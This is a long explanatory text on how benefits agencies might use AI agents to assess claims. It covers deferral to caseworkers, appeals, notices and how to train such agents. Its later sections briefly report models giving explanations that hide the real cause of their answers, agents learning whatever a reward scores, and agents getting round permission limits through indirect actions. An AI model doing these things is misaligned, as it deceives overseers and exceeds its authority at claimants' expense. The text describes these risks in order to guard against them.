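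For each case, the system estimates the expected cost of the model's decision and of a person's decision. It refers the case if the model's expected cost exceeds the person's by more than the cost of the person's time and the delay. The formulas for Rosa used one worker error rate for every case, whereas learning to defer estimates a separate rate for each kind of case.

Suppose an agency has 100 cases of each of three kinds, and workers have time for 200 of them.

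| Kind of case | Agent right | Worker right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faded handwritten payslip | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| A year of self-employment accounts | 75% | 72% | −3 points |
| Unclear who lives in the household | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

An agent that refers every case below 80% confidence would send workers the payslips and the accounts, and the agency would get 255 cases right (95 + 72 + 88). An agent trained with learning to defer would send them the payslips and the household cases, and the agency would get 268 right (95 + 75 + 98). The workers would do the same amount of work, and 13 more people would get the right answer.

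The law can override this calculation. If only a civil servant may deny a claim, the agent has to refer a proposed denial even when it reads accounts better than the staff do. The agency might do better to send the self-employment cases to a specialist than to leave them with the agent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes 2024 work by Alves and colleagues on assigning cases among several experts, taking account of their error rates and how many cases each can handle.

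The method also needs evidence about how well workers do on each kind of case, including cases the agent rarely refers. If workers never see the household cases, the agency won't find out that workers decide them better than the agent does. The agency would have to send workers a small random share of those cases and establish the right answers independently, since workers can also be wrong.

A worker's accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much work a person has done and sets a minimum and maximum for the share of cases it refers. The system works on images, so it is only indirect evidence for benefits work. But the idea still applies, because a worker may be much less careful with her fortieth file than with her fifth.

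### When referrals exceed capacity

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month and its agent refers 20% of them. At 30 minutes each, the 2,000 referrals take 1,000 hours. If each worker has 125 hours a month for reviews, the agency needs eight workers.

Now suppose claims rise by 55%. The agent refers 3,100 cases a month, but the eight workers can still decide only 2,000. The backlog grows by 1,100 a month, so after two months 2,200 people are waiting. That is more than a month's work, so if workers take cases in order, a new referral can no longer get a decision within 30 days. If 60% of those waiting are entitled to $300 a month, 1,320 people are missing a total of $396,000 a month.

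Managers could clear the queue by cutting each review to about 19 minutes, but workers under time pressure are more likely to rely on the agent. They could also lower the referral rate to 13%, but then the agent would decide another 1,100 doubtful cases a month by itself. The agency would still have human review in name. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle.

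*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that caseloads at some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, grew by 55% in 2025. The courts largely attributed the growth to AI-generated claims. The paper covers 84 instances from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to the public's use of AI. Nine involved benefits and social protection. These instances don't establish how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared.

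Longer submissions also add work. Schmitz and colleagues found that requests had become more complex in 90% of their cases, and some letters to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. If the average review in the example rose from 30 to 45 minutes, the 3,100 referrals would take 2,325 hours, more than twice the hours the eight workers have. The agent could summarize the long submissions, but the worker would then depend on the summary to include every important detail.

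Many of these claims may be valid. AI tools help people understand the rules and complete forms that used to put them off, so some of a surge may come from people who should have claimed years ago. Fees, in-person appointments and limits on online claims would quickly reduce the number of claims. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology more than others, and charging for welfare applications is illegal in many places. They think structured forms and digital identity checks could help without that harm, though these take longer to introduce.

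An agency can't rely on hiring after a surge in claims begins. During the pandemic, unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. Ho and colleagues report that one state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. Agencies should therefore decide before a surge which checks they can drop, which staff they can move and which claims must go first, so that a household with no income doesn't have to wait behind a dispute over a $20 deduction.

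### When the deadline passes

If nobody opens a new claimant's referral, the claimant gets no money and no decision they can appeal. Some claimants will give up or assume the agency has turned them down. If the system automatically closes old cases, it denies those claims without anyone having examined them.

A missed agency deadline should therefore never count against the claimant. In Rosa's program, the case could move to the front of the queue after 20 days. On day 30 a supervisor would take it over, and provisional payments would start if the agency had verified her identity and she had answered its questions. The payments could last up to two months while the worker finished the review.

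For 100 claimants like Rosa, two months of payments would cost $60,000. About $36,000 would go to the 60 who are entitled, and $24,000 to the 40 who aren't. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the weights the agency has chosen, but it is limited, and the agency can avoid it by deciding on time. In SNAP, a state can pay before it has the usual proof only in certain situations, such as under the fast service. In other situations, the state would have to move staff to the oldest cases instead.

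A person should keep receiving a benefit the agency wants to end, and owe nothing on a debt it wants to raise, until a worker has decided. At renewal, the agency should extend the award if the household sent its form on time and the law allows an extension.

The choice of default also affects how well the agency staffs its reviews. An agency has more reason to hire workers and keep the queue short if delay costs it money than if it saves money whenever a case goes unanswered. People could try to exploit provisional payments by flooding the agency with claims until it missed its deadlines, so the identity check and the cap on those payments have to stay in place during a surge.

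## Notices, appeals and corrections

Suppose the eligibility worker phones the payroll office of Rosa's old employer, and a clerk tells her that Rosa is "still on the system". The worker wrongly concludes that Rosa still works there and denies the claim on July 24. Rosa left on May 29, the employer paid her May wages in June, and nobody has closed her payroll record.

An appeal can correct this mistake, but only if Rosa can use it. She needs a notice that states the actual reason, because "income too high" doesn't tell her that the dispute is about a job she has left. She needs time to get evidence, since her card company may take weeks to send a statement. She also needs to see her file, where the note of the phone call is the main evidence against her. If she has no money while she waits, she may give up before anyone hears her appeal.

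The reviewer must be able to re-examine the facts, accept new evidence and change the result. Under Robodebt, many reviewing officers repeated the income averaging. A reviewer could repeat the agent's mistake in the same way, so she too should read the original documents before seeing any earlier conclusion.

### Two Supreme Court cases

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, a supervisor reviewed the case, and the city sent a letter giving reasons and seven days' notice. The recipient could reply in writing, but could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped.

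The Court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process required a hearing before welfare benefits are cut off. The recipient must receive timely notice with reasons, and be able to speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result. The Court's main reason was that someone wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while she challenges the decision.

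Justice Black warned in dissent that if the government found it hard to stop payments, it would investigate applicants exhaustively before starting them. The risk is real, so an agency that adds protections for existing recipients should check that new claimants aren't waiting longer as a result.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited *Goldberg*. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after the agency reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

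- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court decided that the government could stop Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. It reasoned that the benefits did not depend on financial need, that the decision to stop them rested largely on medical documents, and that he would get back pay if he won. Justice Brennan objected that Eldridge's family had already lost their home and furniture.

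The Court did not put numbers on these factors, but the earlier cost scale shows how they interact. Suppose a phone call before ending a benefit costs 50 and reduces the chance of a wrongful termination from 10% to 4%. If a wrongful termination costs 1,000, the call prevents an expected loss of 60, which is more than it costs. AI could strengthen the case for more procedure, because an agent can cheaply prepare a detailed notice or organize a file. An agency that uses AI to process cases faster would find it hard to argue that explaining its decisions is too expensive.

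Both cases concerned people who were already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has not settled whether new applicants have the same constitutional protection, so someone like Rosa depends mainly on the program's own law. The Medicaid statute, for example, requires states to offer a hearing to anyone whose claim they deny or fail to act on promptly.

### Florida's Medicaid notices

A large agency can fall far short of these standards. In *Chianne D. v. Harris*, families sued Florida over the notices it sent when it ended Medicaid coverage because of income. After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held in its *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) that the notices violated due process. Florida had ended coverage for nearly 500,000 people in the group the case covered.

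Kimber Taylor, who had a newborn, received a notice that gave no reason. She and her baby still qualified regardless of her income, because the rules protected their coverage for a period after the birth. But the state's call center told her she earned too much, and she believed it. She then had medical bills that Medicaid did not cover, according to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case.

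Florida argued that due process did not require notices to include individual facts. According to Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state said that the law presumes people know the rules and that they could get more information by phone or at a local office. But Avery and colleagues report that waits at the call center often exceeded an hour and that it blocked 54% of calls. The state also argued that more detail would confuse people. The judge replied that if people could work through Medicaid's statutes and policy manual, they could understand a plain statement of the decision.

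Under the ruling, a notice must state the decision, the reasons for it and whom it covers. For a decision about income, Avery and colleagues list the household size, the income the state counted, the income limit, and the person's eligibility category, with an explanation if the category has changed. These details let people check the result. One mother, Jennifer V., could not tell from her notice that the state might have left out members of her household, and household size affects the income limit.

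The federal appeals court upheld the ruling on November 4, 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that even state employees sometimes couldn't tell whose coverage was ending. Florida had argued for years that it couldn't fix the notices, but it sent nearly one million revised ones within months of the order, according to Florida Health Justice Project's *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*. The group, which represented the families, believes significant problems remain.

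### Two notices for Rosa

Here is a bad notice of Rosa's denial:

> Application of 07/01: DENIED. Reason 37: income exceeds program standard. See Policy Manual, section 4.2. You may request a hearing within 90 days. For questions, visit our website.

Rosa knows that she earns $1,500, so she might assume that the limit is lower than that and give up. A better notice would let her see the mistake:

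> July 24
>
> Dear Rosa,
>
> We have denied your claim for $300 a month. This decision covers you and your child.
>
> We decided that you still work for your old employer. You told us you left on May 29, but a wage database lists $2,400 from that employer for June, and the employer's payroll office told us on July 22 that you are "still on the system".
>
> We counted $3,900 a month: $2,400 from that job and $1,500 from your current job. The limit for your household of two is $2,000. Without the $2,400, you would qualify.
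>
> Proof that the job ended could change our decision. For example, you could send a prepaid card statement showing your last wages. We can help you get one.
>
> You can appeal by phone, online, by post or in person until October 22. An official who took no part in this decision will look at all the evidence again. You can see your whole file for free, including our notes of phone calls.
>
> If you appeal by August 7, you can ask us to pay you $300 a month for up to two months while we review your case. If you lose, you may have to repay up to $600.
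>
> An AI agent gathered evidence for this claim. An eligibility worker made the decision. You can call her at the number below.

The most useful sentence is probably "Without the $2,400, you would qualify," because it shows Rosa which fact to dispute. The agent can draft and translate this notice, but the amounts and dates should come directly from the case record. If the agent rewrote them from memory, the notice could contain a mistake that was not in the decision.

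### Payment during an appeal

Before cutting or ending SNAP benefits, a state normally has to give at least 10 days' notice. If the household asks for a hearing in that time, it can keep its old benefit until the decision or the end of its current award, whichever comes first. Someone appealing the denial of a new claim has no benefit to continue, so the offer in Rosa's notice depends on the rules of her fictional program.

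A household that loses its appeal usually has to repay the extra benefits it received while waiting. Suppose a state cuts a monthly benefit from $300 to $200, and the household keeps receiving $300 during a two-month appeal. If it loses, it owes $200, which takes ten months to repay if the state deducts 10% of the new benefit each month. For that household, continued payment is much like an interest-free loan, which is still useful to a family that would otherwise fall behind on rent.

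The risk is harder to judge in Medicaid, because states may be able to recover the cost of care provided during the appeal. A person awaiting surgery can't easily predict that bill. New Jersey used to continue coverage automatically when someone appealed the loss of benefits, under a federal waiver that barred the state from recovering the cost. The waiver expired, and since July 1, 2026 people have had to ask for continued coverage, according to New Jersey DMAHS's *Operational Changes to Fair Hearing Process*.

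Requiring people to request continued benefits during an appeal keeps them from running up debts they didn't choose. But it also means that someone who misses a line in the notice loses coverage, even if her appeal is strong. For food and health benefits, the better default is to continue payment, let people opt out, and recover the money only from those who gave false information, as with provisional payments.

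The equivalent protection for a disputed debt is to hold off collecting it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovery during a dispute, unless a law expressly allows it.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect. The most relevant exception lets a national law authorize these decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards.

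A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a benefits agency to avoid Article 22 by having a worker approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

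The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends denials. If workers accept 99% of its recommendations after a few seconds each, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. If they regularly open the file, make calls and reach different answers, the agency has a much better defense. The judgment did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high agreement rate could also mean that the agent is usually right. Records of what the workers did would help show whether they relied on the agent or reached the same answers themselves.

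The Court added in a 2025 case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. It suggested that an explanation might be enough if it showed how different data would have changed the result, as Rosa's better notice does for the $2,400.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people. The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and automatic logging. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

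### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review and a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said agencies should explain their automation in plain language online, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to audit these systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

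Publishing Robodebt's algorithm would have exposed its income averaging at once. Publishing a language model would reveal less, because its billions of numerical settings don't show how it will treat a late payslip. An agency using an AI agent would need to publish the agent's instructions, defaults and test results, and let experts try it on invented cases.

Other recommendations dealt with the tribunal rulings that the department had ignored. Officials should identify cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior staff, and the tribunal should publish important first-level decisions.

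According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle in November 2023 and promised a legal framework for automated decisions. A new appeals body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, opened in October 2024 with a duty to publish decisions that have significant legal or policy implications. The same reform brought back the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the wider appeal system. The legal framework has moved more slowly, and the government was still consulting on its design in January 2025. A narrower privacy law takes effect on December 10, 2026, and will require organizations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information.

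### What the agent must record

A reviewer can't examine a decision properly without knowing how the agency made it. To use AI in SNAP, states must already tell the USDA Food and Nutrition Service how they will audit individual actions when someone appeals. For Rosa, the record might contain the following.

| Record | Entry for Rosa |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The documents and pages the agent opened, and the wage database's exact reply with its date |
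| Steps | The letter of July 3 to the employer, its address and the lack of a reply |
| Rule version | The $2,000 limit for a household of two, as it stood on July 1 |
| Model version | The exact model, its instructions and the policy passages it retrieved |
| Confidence | 0.60 that the job had ended, and how the agent calculated it |
| Human action | The worker's provisional answer, her question to the payroll clerk, the clerk's exact words, and her final decision with its reason |
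| Notice | The text, date and address, and whether the post office returned it |

The clerk's exact words matter because someone who is "still on the system" may no longer work there. If the worker had recorded only "employer confirms job", the reviewer would have had no reason to doubt it.

The agency has to save this material at the time, because running the agent again may give a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. Florida had a simpler version of this problem. It told the court that adding the income limit to its notices would be an "extra-large project", because its eligibility system did not store the limit it had applied to each person.

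The AI Act generally requires organizations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for benefits, because SNAP debts can go back six years. An agency should keep the record for as long as it can raise a debt or the person can appeal. The agency should also limit who can open the record, since it contains sensitive information.

### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

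If an agent is asked why it recommended a denial, its answer may not give the reasons that produced the recommendation, even if the answer is saved with the case. The model predicts its explanation word by word, like any other text.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) demonstrated this by giving models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may explain themselves more accurately, but an agency would have to test that before relying on their explanations.

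An agent might recommend denying Rosa mainly because her file contains a risk score of 90, but write a convincing explanation based on her wage record. The agency could check for this by removing the score and rerunning the case several times with everything else unchanged. If the recommendation changes, the score affected it, even if the explanation didn't mention it. The test shows only the effect of the item removed, so it can't fully explain the recommendation.

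The reason given in a notice should come from the worker's recorded finding and the evidence she used. If ordinary code calculates the benefit, the agency can also show each step of the calculation. The AI agent's explanation may help staff find relevant pages, but the agency should label it as the agent's account, not as the reason for the decision.

### How few errors appeals reveal

Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims and 170 of the denials are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly denied appeals and wins, the agency learns of 17 errors. The other 153 people get nothing, and a manager who counts successful appeals might conclude that only 1.7% of denials are wrong.

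The share of appeals that succeed can mislead too. If 17 wrongly denied people appeal and win, and 83 correctly denied people appeal and lose, 17% of appeals succeed. If only 34 correctly denied people appeal and lose, a third of appeals succeed, even though the agency has made the same number of mistakes.

Real figures vary just as widely. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same disability program, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those appealed to a late stage. In Robodebt, only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review. In a 2025 analysis of private Medicare plans, the health research organization KFF found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve care in advance, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Those decisions were about treatment rather than eligibility,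 but they show that people may leave most refusals unchallenged even when appeals usually succeed.

Many agencies publish less than this. The West Virginia Board of Review's *June 2026 Report* (2026) lists 185 hearing requests for the month, 76 of them about SNAP, and says all written decisions were on time. It doesn't give the number of denials or the results of the hearings, so readers can't tell how often people appeal or win.

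Florida described the wrongful terminations discussed at trial as four cases out of four million. The judge answered that the state could not withhold the information people needed to find errors and then cite how few they had found in its defense. She also noted that known, recurring system mistakes had caused some of the four, so those mistakes had presumably affected other people.

To find the errors that nobody appeals, an agency has to review a random sample of denials itself.

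### Disabled people denied Medicaid in Michigan

Marie Noon's case shows how much effort a successful appeal can take. She has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that she applied in August 2025 for Freedom to Work, a Medicaid program for disabled people with jobs. The state denied her claim in September, citing incorrect income information and stating that she was not disabled.

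Medicaid should count only half of some disabled people's earnings. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes the eligibility system used the wrong income formula because it failed to register Noon's disability, although the state already had the evidence. When Noon phoned for help, staff did not know about the program. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicine and saw her doctor less often. The state approved her in January 2026, about five months after she applied. Although Noon is a former bank manager and had a specialist lawyer, she nearly gave up several times.

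Her case may not be isolated, as Kolosova's organization receives perhaps two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work denials. In 2024, mental health groups also warned the state that its system was moving disabled people into Plan First, which covers only services such as birth control. In January 2025 the state changed the system to check every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First.

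The state says it knows of no widespread problem with disability coverage and that it did not make the Plan First change to correct system errors. Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, says it found no anomalies causing routine denials. The calls can't settle the dispute, because they would not include people who never found a lawyer. The state could come much closer to settling it by searching for people who were denied on income while its own records showed a disability, then checking a sample by hand.

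### From one appeal to similar cases

Rosa appeals. Her card statement shows wages arriving on June 5 and nothing afterwards. The reviewer asks the payroll office which days the payment covered, learns that it was for May, and approves the claim.

The agency should then find out why the decision was wrong. In Rosa's case, the database listed when the employer paid her rather than when she worked, and the worker took an open payroll record as proof of a current job. Both could easily happen again. The agency should immediately tell staff and the agent to ask employers for the last day worked, and it should hold any similar denials it has not yet sent.

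Next it should search its records for past denials based on wages paid after the date a claimant said she had left her job. Suppose it finds 400, and staff check a random 50 and find 20 wrong. That suggests about 160 errors in all. Checking the other 350 would take 175 hours at 30 minutes each, which is clearly worthwhile. If only one of the 50 had been wrong, a smaller search might be enough.

An agent could help with the search by finding phone notes that describe the same mistake in different words, such as "file not closed" or "employee still listed". It should also look beyond decisions by the same model version, since the worker made part of this mistake herself. But it should not reverse or confirm the decisions on its own, because it may misread the same evidence again.

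The agency also has to decide what to do for the people it finds, which is difficult when the group is very large, as in Florida's case. The state estimated that restoring everyone's coverage would cost about $155 million a month. The judge refused to order this because many of the people no longer qualified or had never disputed the decision, and instead ordered corrective notices and a new chance to appeal. Florida Agency for Health Care Administration and Florida Department of Children and Families' *Defendants' Notice of Compliance* (2026) reports that the state sent the notices by May 1 and had suspended income-based terminations of family Medicaid from February 23. The court's order requires *Defendants' First Monthly Status Report* (2026) and later reports to count the hearing requests, the people reinstated while they wait, and the cases resolved.

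A corrective notice works only if the person opens it and responds, up to three years after losing coverage. In 2023, when new federal guidance changed how New Hampshire should treat some cases, the state directly reinstated 3,176 people, including 1,351 children, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin (2023). Where the mistake is clear and an agency can identify the affected people from its records, it should do the same and pay what it owes without waiting for them to appeal. If it needs another fact, it should ask only for that fact.

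It should also check that the correction worked. After Jennifer V. sued Florida, the state ended her one-year-old's coverage again because of the same error in counting the household.

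## Training the agent to follow the chosen policy

When an appeal exposes a mistake like the one in Rosa's case, the agency has to change how the agent handles later files. Some of these changes are made outside the model, because a language model follows its training and instructions only most of the time, which is not good enough for actions that could leave a family without food money.

### Limits in software

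The most important limit is that no adverse action goes ahead without a worker's approval. The agency can enforce this by setting account permissions that let the agent draft a denial but not send one. If the agency relied on a written instruction instead, and the agent obeyed it 99.9% of the time, about 100 unapproved notices would go out in every 100,000 adverse cases.

The block has to cover indirect routes too. An agent that can't end a benefit directly could still trigger an automatic closure by sending a formal request that nobody answers, so the software should also hold automatic closures until a worker has looked at the case. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, now includes a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agency shouldn't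 depend on that rule where a permission setting could enforce the restriction.

Income limits, benefit formulas and deadlines belong in ordinary code as well. Code can also check the agent's drafts. For example, it could stop a SNAP renewal letter that asks for payslips when the household's income has barely changed, unless the agent gives a specific reason. If the agent should never use a claimant's nationality to judge whether she is telling the truth, the simplest protection is to leave nationality out of the file the agent reads at that step.

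### What the model has to learn

None of these limits will make the agent notice the conflict in Rosa's file, state exactly what is uncertain, and choose a next step, such as writing to the employer.

An agent can get one of the three steps right and another wrong. If it wrongly labels the problem "missing payslip" and refers the claim, the referral may still be reasonable, but the worker will start by looking for the wrong thing. Training cases should therefore record the right answer for each step, not just the final decision.

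**Written instructions** are the easiest method to start with. The agency needs no training data, only a clear policy, and it can change the text the same day the policy changes. But a model may not act on a number in its instructions as a person would. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Google's open model Gemma 27B on a set of questions and then let it decline to answer. Without a stated threshold, the model usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. An agent that behaved the same way would usually decide Rosa's claim, at 0.60 confidence, instead of referring it.

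When the researchers did state a threshold, Gemma adjusted to it but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. If an agency raised the threshold by 10 points, the agent would need about 15 points more confidence to be as likely to decide a case as before, so the agency would get more referrals than planned.

A high referral rate also doesn't prove that the agent is using the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on open models and stated scoring rules, makes this distinction in its title. Suppose an agent refers 20% of claims when its instructions set the threshold at 60%, and still refers 20% when they set it at 95%. The agent is declining to decide some claims, but the threshold in its instructions has no effect on how many.

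**Worked examples** can show what the instructions mean. The agency adds a few solved cases to the instructions, so it needs perhaps a dozen good files rather than thousands. The choice of cases matters a lot. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the instructions give a threshold and two examples, which are the same at every threshold. The model should answer a question about the capital of France and decline one about which number an unnamed person privately chose yesterday. These examples show the model how to decline, but they can't show the difference between 75% and 85% confidence because neither is a borderline case.

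An agency would need varied training examples close to its own thresholds. If every referred example involved a handwritten payslip, the agent might learn to refer cases with handwritten payslips and miss other kinds of doubt.

**Fine-tuning on expert decisions** changes the model itself. Developers show it case files together with what an expert did in each, and adjust its internal settings to make the expert's response more likely. This can teach habits that are hard to put into words, such as how much detail to include in a question to an employer. It takes hundreds or thousands of files, and someone has to update the training when the rules change.

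Training on past decisions can also teach the agent to guess. Suppose workers handled 100 files like Rosa's by phoning each employer. They learned that 60 claimants had left their jobs and 40 had not, but recorded only "approved" or "denied". The two groups look the same in the written files, so a model trained on them learns to give a firm answer that the file doesn't support, and never learns to phone the employer. The training files should contain only what the worker knew at each point and what she did next.

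**Training on a document of principles** is meant to help with situations that no example covers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticized and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and the researchers trained it on the revised answers. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward for further training. The method needs far fewer human labels than fine-tuning, but someone still has to write the principles and realistic hard cases.

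An agent can't decide whether to approve Rosa or refer her from a principle such as "treat claimants fairly". Examples can help, but only if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. An agency's document could easily have the same fault if it explained at length that the agent must not deny claims out of spite but didn't cover harder cases, such as employers who ignore letters. A model that judges its own answers may also approve answers based on its own misreading of a rule.

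The remaining method is **reinforcement learning**, in which the agent tries many cases and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. It needs cases with known answers and a rule for scoring the agent's responses. It is probably the best way to teach the balance between deciding cases and referring them, because wrong decisions lower the agent's score. But the agent will learn whatever the score rewards, including behavior the agency did not intend.

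### A reward for doubtful cases

If the agent earns one point for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one or a referral, it learns never to refer anyone, since even a poor guess has some chance of earning a point. Approving Rosa, for example, earns 0.6 points on average, so the agent learns to approve her.

A penalty for mistakes fixes this. For example, a correct decision could score 1 point, a referral 0, a wrongful approval −4 and a wrongful denial −19. If p is the probability that the claimant is entitled, approving scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.80. Recommending denial scores (1 − p) − 19p on average, which is above zero only when p is less than 0.05, so the agent has to be more than 95% sure that the claimant doesn't qualify.

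| Probability of entitlement | Average score for approving | Average score for recommending denial | Score for referring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −17.00 | 0 | Approve |
| 0.60 (Rosa) | −1.00 | −11.00 | 0 | Refer |
| 0.03 | −3.85 | 0.40 | 0 | Recommend denial |

The general rule comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that tests should tell models how confident to be before answering. If a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, the penalty for a mistake should be t/(1 − t), where t is the desired confidence threshold. This gives a penalty of 4 for t = 0.80 and 19 for t = 0.95. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.

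These scores match the costs used earlier to derive the two thresholds, where a wrongful denial cost 1,000, a wrongful payment 250 and a referral 50. Each score is what the agency saves compared with referring the case, and one point is worth 50 units of cost. The penalties are therefore 250/50 − 1 = 4 for a wrongful payment and 1,000/50 − 1 = 19 for a wrongful denial. If a long queue doubled the cost of a referral to 100, the penalties would fall to 1.5 and 9, and the agent would approve at 60% confidence.

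The same scale can reward asking a question. Using the earlier figures, a letter to Rosa's employer loses the agent 0.2 points but has a 70% chance of earning it 1 point for the right decision. Writing the letter is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points on average, compared with 0 for referring her at once.

An agency wouldn't have to retrain the agent each time its queue changed. Kalai and colleagues suggest that one model could do best at every threshold if the instructions state which one applies. During training, the agency could give the agent the same file with thresholds of 60%, 80% and 95%, and change the penalty to match. Kalai and colleagues also think penalties based on real harms would be ideal but impractical for a general test, because harms depend on the application and its users. A benefits agency has one application, so it has a better chance of setting penalties that reflect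 real harms.

The large penalty for wrongful denials makes training less stable. If an agent recommends 100 denials and 97 are right, its total score is 97 − 57, or 40. One more mistake halves the score to 96 − 76, or 20, so a few mislabeled denials can badly distort training.

### Experiments with calibration and abstention

Researchers have tested simpler versions of this idea. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two scoring rules for training a model to answer factual questions. When declining to answer scored no better than answering wrongly, the model soon almost stopped declining. When a correct answer scored 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model kept declining a meaningful share of questions.

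TruthRL has the model try the same question several times, then compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts are wrong and four decline. The average under the second rule is −0.5, so declining scores above average and training makes it more likely. If four attempts are right and four decline, the average is 0.5, and training makes declining less likely. The model should therefore learn to decline mainly on questions it can't answer, which is more useful than general caution. The researchers saw declining increase in groups that mixed wrong answers with declines and decrease in groups that mixed right answers with declines.

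A penalty of 1 is too small for benefits work. Under the t/(1 − t) rule, it sets the threshold at 50%, so an agent trained this way would approve Rosa and deny someone with a 40% chance of being entitled. An agency could copy the design but would have to set its own penalties.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, trained models to state a probability with each answer. The method, RLCR, gives the usual point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score for the stated probability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 95%, it scores 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong, for an average of about 0.24. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Overstating or understating its confidence lowers its average score. A model that states its chances accurately scores higher on average as those chances improve, so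 the method still rewards finding the right answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the models' calibration, while RLCR improved it substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to kinds of questions not used in training. The worse calibration after ordinary reinforcement learning fits Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier finding that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models less likely to decline to answer.

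RLCR suits an agency that expects to change its thresholds, because the agent supplies a probability and ordinary code compares it with the current threshold. But the Brier score penalizes all mistakes alike, so overconfidence about denials gets the same penalty as equal underconfidence about approvals, and the agency would still need to check denials separately.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either method on benefit claims. The experiments used questions with known answers, and a model that declined to answer had nothing more to do. In Rosa's case, the agent would also have to recognize that the wage record might be out of date, choose whom to ask and wait for a reply. The results make the training worth trying on past claims, but they don't show how many wrongful denials it would prevent.

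### Traps in the case data

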